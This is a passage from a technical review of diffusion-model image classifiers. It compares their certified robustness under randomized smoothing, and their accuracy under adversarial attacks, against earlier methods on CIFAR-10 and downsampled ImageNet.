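The noise level cancels, and the result equals the true distance from the input to the decision boundary at zero, so no valid certificate could be larger. The formula achieves this maximum because the base classifier has a single flat boundary, which is the worst case that the smoothing theorem assumes.

Sampling reduces the certified radius. The table shows the radius that 10,000 votes would certify with α = 0.001 if the count exactly equaled its expected value.

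| σ_τ | Share of votes for +1 | Exact radius | Radius from 10,000 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 94.5% | 0.40 | 0.384 |
| 0.5 | 78.8% | 0.40 | 0.378 |
| 1 | 65.5% | 0.40 | 0.360 |

The radius is σ_τ times a function of the estimated share, so the same error in the estimate causes a larger loss when σ_τ is larger. For real images, the boundary is curved and involves more than two classes, so the exact radius also changes with the noise level and can be much smaller than the true distance to the boundary.

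## Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Chen and colleagues tested the noised classifiers on 512 images from CIFAR-10 and 512 from a 64×64-pixel version of ImageNet. They ran the Certify procedure at three levels of smoothing noise, σ_τ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, with α = 0.001. Each certificate used N = 10,000 votes for CIFAR-10 and N = 1,000 for ImageNet, a tenth as many as in the work they compare with. At each noise level, Certify should issue false certificates for at most about 0.5 of the 512 images on average, too few to change the results.

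Each reported result is the best of the three noise levels at that radius, so one row of results can describe more than one classifier. For APNDC on CIFAR-10, the results up to a radius of 0.75 come from σ_τ = 0.25, where the smoothed classifier labels 91.2% of unperturbed images correctly. The result at radius 1.0 comes from σ_τ = 0.5, where it labels 77.3% correctly. A user has to choose one noise level in advance. The plain diffusion classifier reached about 95%, so smoothing lowers ordinary accuracy by about 4 points at the lower noise level and 18 at the higher one.

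### CIFAR-10 results

The earlier methods either trained a network on noised images or denoised images before classifying them. Of those that trained on noised images, Horváth and colleagues and Yang and colleagues each used ensembles of networks. Carlini and colleagues denoised each noised image in a single pass, then classified it with a vision transformer or a Wide ResNet (a convolutional network). They also tried fine-tuning these classifiers on denoised images. *DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) denoised each noised copy 40 times with different random draws, using ten steps each time, and took the majority label as that copy's vote.

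The table gives certified accuracy in percent at four radii. The figures for noise-trained networks are those that Carlini and colleagues collected.

| Method | Extra training data | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training (Cohen and colleagues) | No | 61.0 | 43.0 | 32.0 | 22.0 |
| Adversarial noise training (Salman and colleagues) | No | 67.4 | 57.6 | 47.8 | 38.3 |
| Adversarial noise training (Salman and colleagues) | Yes | 74.9 | 63.4 | 51.9 | 39.6 |
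| Ensemble (Horváth and colleagues) | No | 70.6 | 60.4 | 52.4 | 38.8 |
| Ensemble (Yang and colleagues) | No | 70.4 | 60.2 | 50.5 | 39.8 |
| Denoise once, vision transformer | Yes | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| Denoise once, fine-tuned vision transformer | Yes | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |
| Denoise once, fine-tuned Wide ResNet | No | 76.7 | 63.8 | 49.5 | 36.4 |
| DensePure | Yes | 76.6 | 64.6 | 50.4 | 37.4 |
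| APNDC, 1,000 noise levels | No | **82.2** | **70.7** | **54.5** | 38.2 |

APNDC has the highest certified accuracy at the three smaller radii, which supports Chen and colleagues' claim of over 80% at radius 0.25 and over 70% at 0.5. They report leads of 5.6, 6.1 and 4.1 points over DensePure, which they treat as the previous state of the art. Compared with the strongest earlier entry in the table at each radius, APNDC leads by 2.9, 5.2 and 2.1 points, and it trails by 1.6 points at radius 1.0.

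The difference arises partly because their table omits the fine-tuned classifiers. It also gives lower numbers for the unmodified vision transformer (73.8, 56.2, 41.6 and 31.0%) than Carlini and colleagues published. Chen and colleagues copied that row from *DensePure* and state that it matches the original paper, but Xiao and colleagues name it as the one exception. The table also lists the adversarially trained networks of Salman and colleagues with 41.0% at radius 0.75 and 32.0% at radius 1.0, six or seven points below the figures above.

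Chen and colleagues cite another strong competitor, *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), but leave it out of their table. DiffSmooth denoises each noisy copy once, makes several new copies of the result with a smaller amount of noise, and averages a noise-trained classifier's answers on them to obtain one vote. Its reported certified accuracy at radius 1.0 is 43.6%, more than five points above APNDC's.

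Zhang and colleagues also report 59.2% at radius 0.5, well below APNDC's 70.7%, but this figure may be for another radius, because they give 42.8% as the previous best at 0.5 when DensePure had already reached 64.6%. Their summary of results contains at least one error. It lists 53.0% on ImageNet at radius 1.5 and 48.2% at radius 1.0, but certified accuracy cannot increase with the radius, because an image certified at 1.5 is also certified at 1.0.

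### Comparing the diffusion classifiers

Chen and colleagues also tested EPNDC, APNDC with fewer noise levels, and a simple alternative that denoises the copy, then classifies it with the plain diffusion classifier.

| Method | Unperturbed images | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoise, then plain diffusion classifier | 87.5 | 68.8 | 41.2 | 25.6 |
| EPNDC, 100 noise levels | 89.1 | 77.4 | 35.7 | 24.4 |
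| APNDC, 100 noise levels | 89.5 | 80.7 | 50.8 | 35.2 |
| APNDC, 1,000 noise levels | 91.2 | 82.2 | 54.5 | 38.2 |

(The first column of results is for σ_τ = 0.25.)

EPNDC's certified accuracy is almost nine points higher than the simple heuristic method's at radius 0.25 but more than five points lower at 0.75. Chen and colleagues' claim that the methods derived from theory greatly outperform the heuristic one therefore holds only for APNDC. EPNDC is also 0.7 points above the fine-tuned Wide ResNet at radius 0.25 but almost 17 points below the best ensemble at 0.75, although they describe it as the state of the art among methods without extra data.

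EPNDC's steep decline probably comes from its noisy target. At σ_τ = 0.25, certifying a radius of 0.75 requires almost every vote to be correct, so a few random mistakes that hardly matter at radius 0.25 prevent certification at 0.75. APNDC's denoised target removes much of this randomness.

The simple alternative, denoising the image and then applying a diffusion classifier, performs about as well as denoising followed by an ordinary Wide ResNet without fine-tuning, for which Carlini and colleagues report 70.6%, 40.0% and 26.1% at the same three radii. A diffusion classifier therefore has no clear advantage for classifying denoised images, and APNDC's gain depends on how it uses the noised copy.

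### How the number of votes limits the radius

At σ_τ = 0.25, the certified radius cannot exceed 0.80 (3.20σ_τ) with 10,000 votes, even if they are unanimous. The limit is 0.62 with 1,000 votes and 0.95 with 100,000.

Certificates close to the limit allow very few wrong votes. A radius of 0.75 at σ_τ = 0.25 requires the lower bound on pA to reach Φ(3), or 99.865%. If the true share of wrong votes were 0.135%, a sample of 10,000 would contain 13.5 on average. The Clopper–Pearson method accepts the bound only if a count as low as the one observed would then have a probability of at most 0.001. Three or fewer wrong votes would have a probability of 0.0007, and four or fewer would have a probability of 0.0026, so at most three votes can be wrong.

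The next table shows the largest share of wrong votes that still permits the certificate under the same test for other radii and sample sizes, again with σ_τ = 0.25.

| Radius | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | N = 100,000 | Unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12.3% | 14.7% | 15.5% | 15.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| 0.75 | Impossible | 0.03% | 0.10% | 0.13% |
| 1.0 | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible | 0.003% |

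The shares depend only on the radius divided by σ_τ, so for σ_τ = 0.5 the same rows apply to radii of 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. The published results follow this pattern. At σ = 0.25, every classifier that Carlini and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 has a certified accuracy of 0.0% at radius 1.0, even with 100,000 votes.

Chen and colleagues argue that using fewer votes (a smaller N) puts them at a disadvantage, especially at high noise levels. For the accuracies they report, the disadvantage is greatest where the radius is large relative to the noise. For example, with 10,000 votes, an image for which 0.05% of votes are wrong is certified at radius 0.75 in only about 27% of runs, because certification allows at most three wrong votes and five are expected. With 100,000 votes, it would almost always be certified. APNDC's 54.5% at radius 0.75 could therefore rise noticeably with more votes.

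Ten times as many votes would probably change the result at radius 1.0 very little. That result uses σ_τ = 0.5, where the extra votes would raise the permitted share of errors only from 1.8% to 2.1%, so the small sample is unlikely to explain most of the five-point gap to *DiffSmooth*. A noise level between 0.25 and 0.5 might help more. As Carlini and colleagues point out, a diffusion model can handle other noise levels without retraining, and the field's habit of testing only three levels began with methods that needed a new network for each.

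### How reliable the CIFAR-10 comparison is

With 512 images, the standard error of APNDC's certified accuracy is 1.7 points at radius 0.25, 2.0 at 0.5, and 2.2 at 0.75. DensePure's results are all multiples of 0.2%, which suggests it was tested on 500 images and has similar standard errors. If the two samples are independent, APNDC's lead over DensePure is slightly more than two standard errors of the difference at radii 0.25 and 0.5, and 1.3 at radius 0.75. The first two leads are probably real, but the third could be due to chance.

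Carlini and colleagues used all 10,000 test images, so their figures are more precise. APNDC's lead over their fine-tuned vision transformer is 1.7 standard errors at radius 0.25 and about 2.5 at 0.5 and 0.75. This lead is therefore clearest at the middle radii, unlike the lead over DensePure in the headline comparison. Comparing loss weights on test images may also bias the results in APNDC's favour.

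The benefit of extra training data depends on whether the classifier is fine-tuned on denoised images, which a yes-or-no entry in a table does not show. APNDC's diffusion model was trained only on CIFAR-10, whereas the vision transformer was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection of photographs. Without fine-tuning, the transformer beats a Wide ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10 by five to seven points at every radius. After both are fine-tuned on denoised images, the transformer leads by 2.6 points at radius 0.25 and 1.7 at 0.5, and is slightly behind at larger radii. Most of its advantage thus came from handling denoised images better, which a classifier can also learn to do from CIFAR-10 alone.

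DensePure seems to depend even less on the extra data. Xiao and colleagues replaced the transformer with a Wide ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10 and obtained almost the same certified accuracy as before, 77.0% at radius 0.25 and 50.0% at 0.75. These are whole percentages, which suggests that they tested on only about 100 images. APNDC's results without extra data are impressive, but the extra data cannot have given DensePure much of an advantage.

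The best test of the classifier itself keeps the diffusion model the same. Chen and colleagues repeated the denoise-then-classify experiment with EDM, the diffusion model they use for APNDC, and a Wide ResNet. Certified accuracy was 76.56%, 59.76% and 41.01% at radii 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, which is 5.6, 10.9 and 13.5 points below APNDC. They conclude that the choice of diffusion model matters little, since these figures resemble those in their table for the method of Carlini and colleagues. But they also changed the classifier, so the two effects could have cancelled out.

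Denoise-then-classify can also be improved. In experiments by Carlini and colleagues, fine-tuning raised the Wide ResNet's certified accuracy by 6 to 10 points. They also replaced the single denoising pass with EDM's deterministic sampler, which removes noise in 18 steps without adding new noise. The Wide ResNet's accuracy on denoised images rose from 64.0% to 73.0% at σ = 0.5 and from 35.8% to 53.8% at σ = 1.0. They did not report certificates for this version, but more accurate votes at high noise should help most at the larger radii, where APNDC has little or no lead.

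### ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels

APNDC's lead is wider on the small ImageNet images. The table compares it with DensePure and two noise-training methods. Consistency regularisation (Jeong and Shin) trains a network to give similar answers on different noisy copies of an image. MACER (Zhai et al.) trains a network to enlarge the certified radius directly.

| Method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
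| Consistency regularisation | 36.9 | 31.5 | 26.0 | 16.6 |
| MACER | 35.7 | 27.1 | 15.6 | 11.3 |
| DensePure | 35.4 | 29.3 | 26.0 | 18.6 |
| APNDC | **46.3** | **38.3** | **35.2** | **32.8** |

A single denoising step followed by classification reached certified accuracies of 37.5%, 30.7% and 24.6% at the three smaller radii. APNDC leads DensePure by 9 to 14 points, which is at least three standard errors if both used 512 images, even though APNDC had only 1,000 votes per certificate. With so few votes, it could not certify any radius beyond 0.62 at σ_τ = 0.25 and had to use a higher noise level for the last two columns.

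Chen and colleagues produced the baseline results themselves. They found no code for ImageNet at this resolution, so they retrained ResNet-50 with each noise-training method, using the default settings for ordinary ImageNet, which may not suit smaller pictures. For the denoising methods, they shrank each picture to 64 by 64 pixels, enlarged it to 256 by 256 and used the result as input. This gives every method the same information, but the enlarged pictures are blurrier than normal photographs.

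There is some evidence that this treatment hurt the denoising methods. At full resolution, DensePure certifies 77.8% at radius 0.5, compared with 71.1% for the single denoising pass of Carlini and colleagues. On the small pictures, DensePure does slightly worse than the single pass, at 29.3% compared with 30.7%. Fine-tuning the classifier on enlarged, denoised pictures would be a fairer test, given how much fine-tuning helped on CIFAR-10.

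APNDC's certificates hold up unexpectedly well under heavier noise on ImageNet. A radius of 0.5 at σ_τ = 0.25 and a radius of 1.0 at σ_τ = 0.5 require the same share of correct votes. On CIFAR-10, the proportion of correctly classified images that APNDC certifies falls from 78% in the first case to 49% in the second, as expected with heavier noise. On ImageNet, it rises from 70% (38.3 out of 54.4) to 75% (32.8 out of 43.5), while the proportion for consistency regularisation drops from 72% to 53%. Chen and colleagues do not explain the difference. It accounts for much of APNDC's lead at radius 1.0, so that result in particular needs an independent check.

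### Why full-resolution results are not comparable

Published ImageNet results normally use images of 224 by 224 pixels or more. At radius 1.0, Carlini and colleagues certify 54.3% of images and Xiao and colleagues certify 67.0%, compared with 32.8% for APNDC. The two higher results used a large transformer trained on ImageNet-21k, but they are hard to compare with APNDC's mainly because the same L2 radius represents a different amount of change at each resolution.

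If a classifier first shrinks a 256 by 256 picture to 64 by 64 pixels by averaging blocks of 16 pixels, a certified radius of R on the small picture guarantees a radius of 4R on the large one. Averaging divides the norm of any perturbation by at least four, because the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares. The factor is exactly four when an attacker adds the same amount a to all D values. The perturbation then has norm a√D, and averaging leaves a unchanged but divides D by 16.

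By this conversion, APNDC's 46.3% certified accuracy at radius 0.25 corresponds to the same accuracy at radius 1.0 on large images, which is still below both denoising methods. Its 35.2% at radius 0.75 corresponds to 35.2% at radius 3.0, which is higher than the 13.1% certified by Carlini and colleagues and the 25.8% certified by DensePure.

Part of this reversal is unrelated to diffusion classifiers. Consistency regularisation has a certified accuracy of 24.0% at radius 2.0 on full-size images, while its result on small images converts to 31.5% at that radius. Averaging pixels removes both noise and detail, which helps at large radii and hurts at small ones. The converted figures are only roughly comparable with the published ones because the experiments used different test images and may have cropped and shrunk them differently.

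Chen and colleagues say they used small images because no conditional diffusion model was available at 256 by 256 pixels. DiT, which Li and colleagues used as a classifier, is a conditional model at that size, but it adds noise to a compressed version of the image. The noised classifiers need a model whose noise matches the pixel noise of randomized smoothing, so DiT could not directly replace the model Chen and colleagues used.

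### Where the results stand in 2026

Networks with a built-in Lipschitz constant are the main alternative to smoothing for L2 certificates. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds such a network from orthogonal matrices, which preserve distances, and other operations that never increase them. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore at most 1, and its certificates hold with certainty, unlike those from smoothing.

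The best *LipNeXt* model has 512 million parameters and correctly classifies 92.7% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 images. Its training set included images generated by a diffusion model. Researchers test Lipschitz networks at a different set of standard radii, but they can still compare them with APNDC because APNDC's certified accuracy at one radius is a lower bound on its certified accuracy at any smaller radius.

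| Radius | BRONet (2025) | *LipNeXt* (2026) | APNDC (2024), at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 = 0.14 | 78.3 | 81.7 | 82.2 |
| 72/255 = 0.28 | 67.4 | 68.6 | 70.7 |
| 108/255 = 0.42 | 54.5 | 55.8 | 70.7 |

(BRONet, by Lai and colleagues, is the best earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison by Hu and colleagues, and its training also included generated images.)

APNDC is well ahead at a radius of 0.42. At the two smaller radii, APNDC's lower limits are within sampling error of *LipNeXt*, although its actual accuracy is probably higher. The 2024 figures therefore still exceed those of the best Lipschitz networks in this comparison, at least at radii near 0.5.

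Lipschitz networks have also improved partly because of diffusion models. Adding generated images to the training data of a 256-million-parameter *LipNeXt* raised its certified accuracy from 73.2% to 79.2% at the smallest radius and from 43.3% to 54.9% at the largest. The diffusion model does not have to be run during certification. On ImageNet, Lipschitz networks remain far behind smoothing, with the best *LipNeXt* model reaching 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1.0.

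Some results in recent smoothing papers are not comparable with L2 radii and do not belong in the same table. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) uses noise that differs between directions and evaluates it partly with a measure called ALM, which is equivalent to the radius only when the noise is equal in all directions. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certified accuracy for perturbations measured in the L1 and L∞ norms.

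*VanillaBench* (2026), a leaderboard based on attacks, lists a CIFAR-10 model with 87.28% accuracy under attack at L2 radius 0.5. This is more than 16 points above APNDC's certified accuracy, but the model has no certificate.

Among the results compared here, APNDC has the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radii 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and *DiffSmooth* has the highest at radius 1.0. Chen and colleagues tested only CIFAR-10 and the reduced ImageNet, both of which consist of small photographs of everyday objects. Their results provide little evidence about accuracy on fine-grained categories or medical images, where smoothing noise could hide the details that distinguish classes.

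## Robustness under attack compared with the certificates

The plain diffusion classifier has tiny certificates, so nearly all the evidence for its robustness comes from attacks, which give only an upper limit on robust accuracy. In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, Chen and colleagues attacked this classifier, a modified version of it and several competitors on 512 CIFAR-10 images.

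The evaluation mainly used AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks in which an image counts as robust only if every attack fails. One test allowed perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 0.5. Another limited the L∞ norm, the largest change to any single value, to 8/255, or eight brightness steps. The evaluation also used StAdv, which shifts pixels' positions slightly instead of changing their values.

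### Accuracy under attack

The table gives the percentage of images that each classifier labels correctly. The Robust Diffusion Classifier (RDC) is a diffusion classifier that first moves the image towards higher likelihood. JEM is an earlier generative classifier. DiffPure adds noise to the image, removes it in many steps and passes the result to an ordinary network. The two adversarially trained networks learned partly from images generated by EDM.

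| Classifier | No attack | L∞ 8/255 | L2 0.5 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diffusion classifier | 93.55 | 35.94 | 76.95 | 93.55 |
| RDC | 89.85 | 75.67 | 82.03 | 89.45 |
| Score-based generative classifier (2021) | 95.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| JEM | 92.90 | 8.20 | 26.37 | 0.05 |
| DiffPure | 90.97 | 44.53 | 72.65 | 12.89 |
| Adversarial training against L∞ | 93.36 | 70.90 | 69.73 | 2.93 |
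| Adversarial training against L2 | 95.90 | 53.32 | 84.77 | 5.08 |

(RDC's 75.67% does not correspond to a whole number of images out of 512, so it may be an average or a misprint.)

Comparing likelihoods does not by itself make a classifier robust. The 2021 classifier of Zimmermann and colleagues also compares likelihoods, yet the attacks make it misclassify every image. The plain diffusion classifier does far better, but only against small perturbations. An L∞ perturbation of 8/255 can have an L2 norm as large as (8/255)√3,072 = 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit in the other test. Against L∞ perturbations of this size, the plain classifier is about half as accurate as the network trained against such attacks.

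RDC leads that network by 4.77 points under the L∞ attack but trails the network trained against L2 perturbations by 2.74 points under the L2 attack. Chen and colleagues emphasise an average lead of more than 30 points over the three attacks, but most of that lead comes from StAdv. RDC averages 78.85% over the L∞ and L2 attacks, compared with 70.32% for the best adversarially trained network in the table.

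The plain classifier has exactly the same accuracy under the StAdv attack as it has without an attack, so this result needs an independent check. The classifier may be robust to small shifts, or the attack may have failed to find useful gradients.

Tests on other datasets used fewer images. On 128 images from CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack at L∞ 8/255 was 39.06% for the plain classifier, 53.12% for RDC and 42.67% for the best adversarially trained network. On 256 images from a nine-class version of ImageNet, accuracy under attack at 4/255 was 58.40% for RDC and 56.64% for the best competitor, a difference of four or five images.

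### The ideal diffusion classifier

Chen and colleagues argue that the weakness lies in the trained network and not in the method. Their evidence is the optimal network described earlier, which averages stored images x_i of the given class. A theorem gives its estimate exactly:

h*(x_t, σ_t, y) = Σ_i s_i x_i, with s_i proportional to exp(−‖x_t − x_i‖²/(2σ_t²)).

Here s_i is the probability, from Bayes' theorem, that x_t came from x_i. Substituting this estimate into the diffusion loss gives the ideal classifier's score for label y:

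−E[(1/σ_t²) ‖x − Σ_i s_i x_i‖²],

where the average runs over noise draws and noise levels. Under AutoAttack this classifier kept 100% accuracy at both L∞ 8/255 and L2 0.5.

This result is almost inevitable, because the classifier acts much like a nearest-neighbour rule and its stored images include the test images with their correct labels. An attacked image is at most 1.74 from its original, so by the triangle inequality, a nearest-neighbour rule can make a mistake only if a stored image of another class lies within 3.48 of that original. For the L2 attack, this distance is 1.0. Two unrelated CIFAR-10 images typically differ by about 20, given a standard deviation of 0.25 per pixel value.

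Any classifier that looked up the closest test image would therefore do about as well. Chen and colleagues take the 100% as confirmation that accurate density estimation makes classification robust, but the ideal model's density consists of spikes at the stored images and does not accurately describe photographs in general. Removing the test images from the collection would give a fairer test. The classifier would then compare each new picture with training images by pixel distance, which is known to work poorly on CIFAR-10.

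### Likelihood maximization

RDC tries to reduce the trained network's large diffusion loss on attacked images by adjusting each image before classifying it. Since the correct label is unknown, it uses the loss of the denoiser without a label:

1. Draw one noise level and one noise sample at random, and compute the gradient of the unlabelled diffusion loss with respect to the image.
2. Add the normalised gradient to a running total (momentum), and move the image in the direction that lowers the loss.
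3. Limit the total change to any value to 8/255.
4. Repeat until the image has moved five times, then give it to the diffusion classifier.

Chen and colleagues call this likelihood maximization, because lowering the loss raises the lower bound on log p(x). The limit of 8/255 equals the size of the L∞ attack, so in principle the procedure could move an attacked image back to its original. They chose the limit by comparing accuracy at different limits on the first 100 test images, attacked at the same size. Accuracy rose with the limit at first, then fell as larger changes began to move images into other classes.

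The published step size does not fit the rest of the description. With a step of 0.1 and a gradient divided by the sum of its absolute values, five steps change each pixel value by at most 0.0005 on average, or an eighth of a brightness step, so the limit of eight brightness steps would hardly matter. The implementation probably divides by the mean absolute value instead, which would make the steps 3,072 times larger.

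Likelihood maximization also makes an ordinary classifier more robust. Applying it before a Wide ResNet gives a robust accuracy of 71.68% at L∞ 8/255 and 75.00% at L2 0.5. RDC reaches 80.07% and 84.76% with the original EDM network. RDC's lower figures in the table come from a faster network that Chen and colleagues trained to handle all classes in one pass.

### Tests for hidden gradients

A gradient-based attack can fail either because the classifier is robust or because the defence hides the gradient that leads to a harmful perturbation. The second possibility is a concern for RDC because its extra steps are random and are themselves gradient steps. Differentiating through them requires second derivatives, which take so much memory that Chen and colleagues could differentiate through only one step. Their default attack therefore uses an approximation called BPDA, which runs all five steps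 forwards but computes the gradient as if they had left the image unchanged.

The most direct check compares the two attacks on a single-step version of RDC. Accuracy was 69.53% with exact gradients and 69.92% with BPDA, a difference of two images. This supports the approximation for one step, but its errors could accumulate over five steps.

In a second check, the attacker accounts for likelihood maximization by looking for an image that produces the wrong label and already has a low unlabelled loss, so that the procedure moves it little. Chen and colleagues tried weights of 0, 1 and 10 on the unlabelled loss and counted a success if any of them worked. RDC's robust accuracy was 77.54%, higher than under the default attack. A weight of zero gives an ordinary attack, and adding two more attempts cannot make it weaker. This attack must therefore have lacked something that the default one had,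 so its failure is weak evidence of robustness.

They also tested whether randomness was disrupting the attack. Ten gradients computed for the same image had an average cosine similarity of about 0.985, while DiffPure's gradients varied more than 640 times as much. On 64 images, RDC's accuracy was 68.75% whether the attacker used the gradient from one random run or averaged it over five or ten. RDC's gradients had not vanished either, since they were about as large as those of adversarially trained networks. These tests make random or vanishing gradients an unlikely explanation for RDC's accuracy under attack, but a stable gradient can still point in the wrong direction if BPDA is a poor approximation.

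Another attack altered each image to make its class scores match those of an image from a different class. RDC's accuracy was 90.04% under this attack and 89.85% without any attack, so the attack had essentially no effect and provides little evidence about RDC's robustness.

Chen and colleagues trained a similar diffusion network with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, instead of the denoising loss. It labelled 82.48% of test images correctly but none under attack, so the attack can break a classifier of this general form. The result also suggests that robustness comes from learning to remove noise, and that averaging over noise at prediction time is not enough.

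Two other results cast doubt on RDC's figures. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 53.52% with the default attack settings, but fell to 44.53% with exact gradients, a larger step size and averaging over random runs. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) offers the explanation that BPDA works well on simple filters because they leave an image nearly unchanged, whereas diffusion purifiers make structured changes even to clean images. Likelihood maximization makes smaller changes than DiffPure. But BPDA assumes that the output changes with the input, and this is wrong to the extent that likelihood maximization undoes an attack.

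When each step of likelihood maximization used all noise levels instead of one random level, accuracy with the Wide ResNet fell from 71.68% to 2.34%. Chen and colleagues believe that the randomness smooths the classifier and does not merely hinder the attack. RDC depends less on randomness. The version that uses all noise levels kept 73.24% accuracy, although this figure also relies on BPDA.

The plain classifier's 76.95% and 35.94% are more trustworthy than any of the RDC figures because AutoAttack can differentiate the plain classifier directly, and the classifier's gradients vary little from run to run. RDC's results are provisional until someone attacks all five steps with exact gradients.

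### Later re-evaluations and current work

Researchers have re-tested diffusion purification much more than diffusion classifiers. DiffPure's developers originally reported 71.29% robust accuracy at L∞ 8/255. *ADBM* (2024) reduced this to 45.83% on 512 images, using full gradients, many iterations and many random runs. That is close to the 44.53% that Chen and colleagues found. According to *FlowPure* (2025), published work has often overestimated the robustness of diffusion purification. It names DiffHammer, which searches for vulnerable random paths through the purifier, as the strongest adaptive attack. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) says purification is hard to test because of its internal randomness and the resources needed to compute full gradients.

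No comparable re-test of the plain diffusion classifier or RDC seems to have appeared by late 2026. RobustBench, a widely used ranking of robust classifiers, does not provide one. RDC uses both randomness and optimisation loops at prediction time, and Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) explain in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* that RobustBench excludes defences that rely on either, because adaptive attacks often break them.

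Recent work has focused on the internal features of diffusion models. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) trained small classifiers on features from a frozen diffusion model that had learned without labels. Their method needs no adversarial training and only one pass through the diffusion network per prediction. On CIFAR-10, one version reached 81% accuracy without an attack and 46% under AutoAttack.

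AutoAttack includes an attack called APGD, so accuracy under AutoAttack should not exceed accuracy under APGD alone. For this version, however, Yagoda and colleagues report 33.40% under APGD, about 13 points less than under AutoAttack, which suggests the AutoAttack figure may be too high. The features depend on random noise, and when Huang and colleagues averaged the attack's gradients over that noise, accuracy fell from 46.0% to 17.3%. With the noise fixed, they found that diffusion features resist small perturbations better than those of a normally trained network but still need adversarial training to be competitive.

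Huang and colleagues instead use diffusion features to guide adversarial training. The classifier is trained so that its features for an attacked image resemble the diffusion model's features for the same image. Their best CIFAR-10 network labels 95.13% of images correctly without an attack, 72.03% under L∞ attacks of size 8/255 and 73.68% under L2 attacks of size 0.5. Without the guidance, the figures are 94.35%, 71.31% and 72.00%. The gains are small, but prediction takes only one pass through an ordinary network.

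One comparison supports the idea that learning to denoise makes features robust. With a smaller network, guidance from diffusion features raised accuracy at L∞ 8/255 from 63.35% to 64.09%. Guidance from the features of a network of the same design, trained to classify noisy images rather than denoise them, lowered it to 62.62%.

### Which classifier each figure describes

The attacked accuracy of 76.95% and the certified accuracy of 70.7% are both for an L2 norm of 0.5, but they were measured on different classifiers. Chen and colleagues attacked the plain classifier, whereas the certificate applies to APNDC's majority vote over noised copies of the input.

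| Classifier | No attack | Under attack at L2 0.5 | Certified at L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diffusion classifier | 93.55% | 76.95% | None (average radius 0.0002) |
| RDC | 89.85% | 82.03% | None |
| Smoothed APNDC, σ_τ = 0.25 | 91.2% | Not reported | 70.7% |

For the smoothed APNDC, the true robust accuracy lies between 70.7% and 91.2%, so the table does not show that the certificate is within about six points of the truth. For the plain classifier, the true robust accuracy is at most 76.95%, and the Lipschitz certificate gives no useful lower limit at this size. That certificate does not cover RDC, because likelihood maximization could move two nearby images in different directions.

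An attack on the smoothed APNDC would narrow the range in which its true robust accuracy could lie. In *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), the attacker averages over 32 noised copies of each image to target the vote rather than the base classifier. With ten classes and 100 noise levels, the same attack on APNDC would require differentiating through about 32,000 network passes at every step.

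### What the certificate leaves out

An L2 certificate implies a weaker L∞ certificate, because if none of an image's D values changes by more than a, the L2 norm of the change is at most a√D. On CIFAR-10, an L2 radius of 0.5 therefore covers every L∞ perturbation up to 2.3/255, so the 70.7% is not a lower bound on accuracy under the attacks at 8/255. Covering 8/255 requires an L2 radius of 1.74. With 10,000 votes, even a unanimous vote at σ_τ = 0.5 certifies a radius of only 1.60, so APNDC would need the heaviest smoothing noise, σ_τ = 1.0.

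Changes that look minor can also be large in L2 norm. Brightening every value in a CIFAR-10 image by five steps produces a perturbation of norm 1.09, which exceeds the largest radius for which APNDC's certified accuracy appears in the comparison with other methods. Small shifts and rotations can also produce large L2 perturbations. The classifier may still classify all of these images correctly, but the certificate does not guarantee it.

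A certificate also does not show that the predicted label is right. Experimenters can check the label, but a user with a new image has only the label and a radius.

The certificate is still useful when the classifier receives an image that someone has already altered. If the altered image has certified radius R and the original lies closer than R to it, the ideal vote gives both images the same label.

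Each certificate has a small chance α of being false, and this chance adds up over many images. With α = 0.001, the chance of at least one false certificate among 1,000 images can be as high as 63%. An attacker who can resubmit an image gets another chance at a false certificate each time the system certifies it with fresh noise.

### Whether the plain classifier is preferable in practice

In their paper on certificates, Chen and colleagues nevertheless recommend the plain classifier for practical use, because it uses versions of the image at every noise level. The cleaner versions keep the detail needed for accuracy, and the noise in the others masks an attack.

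Smoothing already lowers accuracy on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images, which supports the argument about accuracy. The loss may be greater when there are many similar classes. In the CIFAR-100 tests by Chen and colleagues, DiffPure, which also adds noise before classifying, was correct on 39.06% of unattacked images, compared with 79.69% for the plain classifier.

The argument about robustness is weaker. A perturbation of norm 0.5 shifts the distribution of noisy inputs by 0.5/σ standard deviations, which is five at σ = 0.1 and one at σ = 0.5. Noise therefore hides such a perturbation well only at levels above about 0.5. With EDM's training weights on equally spaced levels, about three quarters of the total weight lies below σ = 0.5. Denoising errors differ less between labels at low noise, so these levels may influence the prediction less than their weight suggests, but an attacker can still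 exploit them, which smoothing prevents.

The published figures also imply that, at an L2 norm of 0.5, the plain classifier's robust accuracy is at most about six percentage points higher than that of the smoothed APNDC, apart from sampling error, and it may well be lower. The plain classifier's robust accuracy is at most 76.95% at that norm, and the smoothed APNDC's is at least 70.7%. For larger L2 perturbations, of norm 1.74, the L∞ attack shows that the plain classifier's accuracy is at most 35.94%.

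## The cost of a prediction and of a certificate

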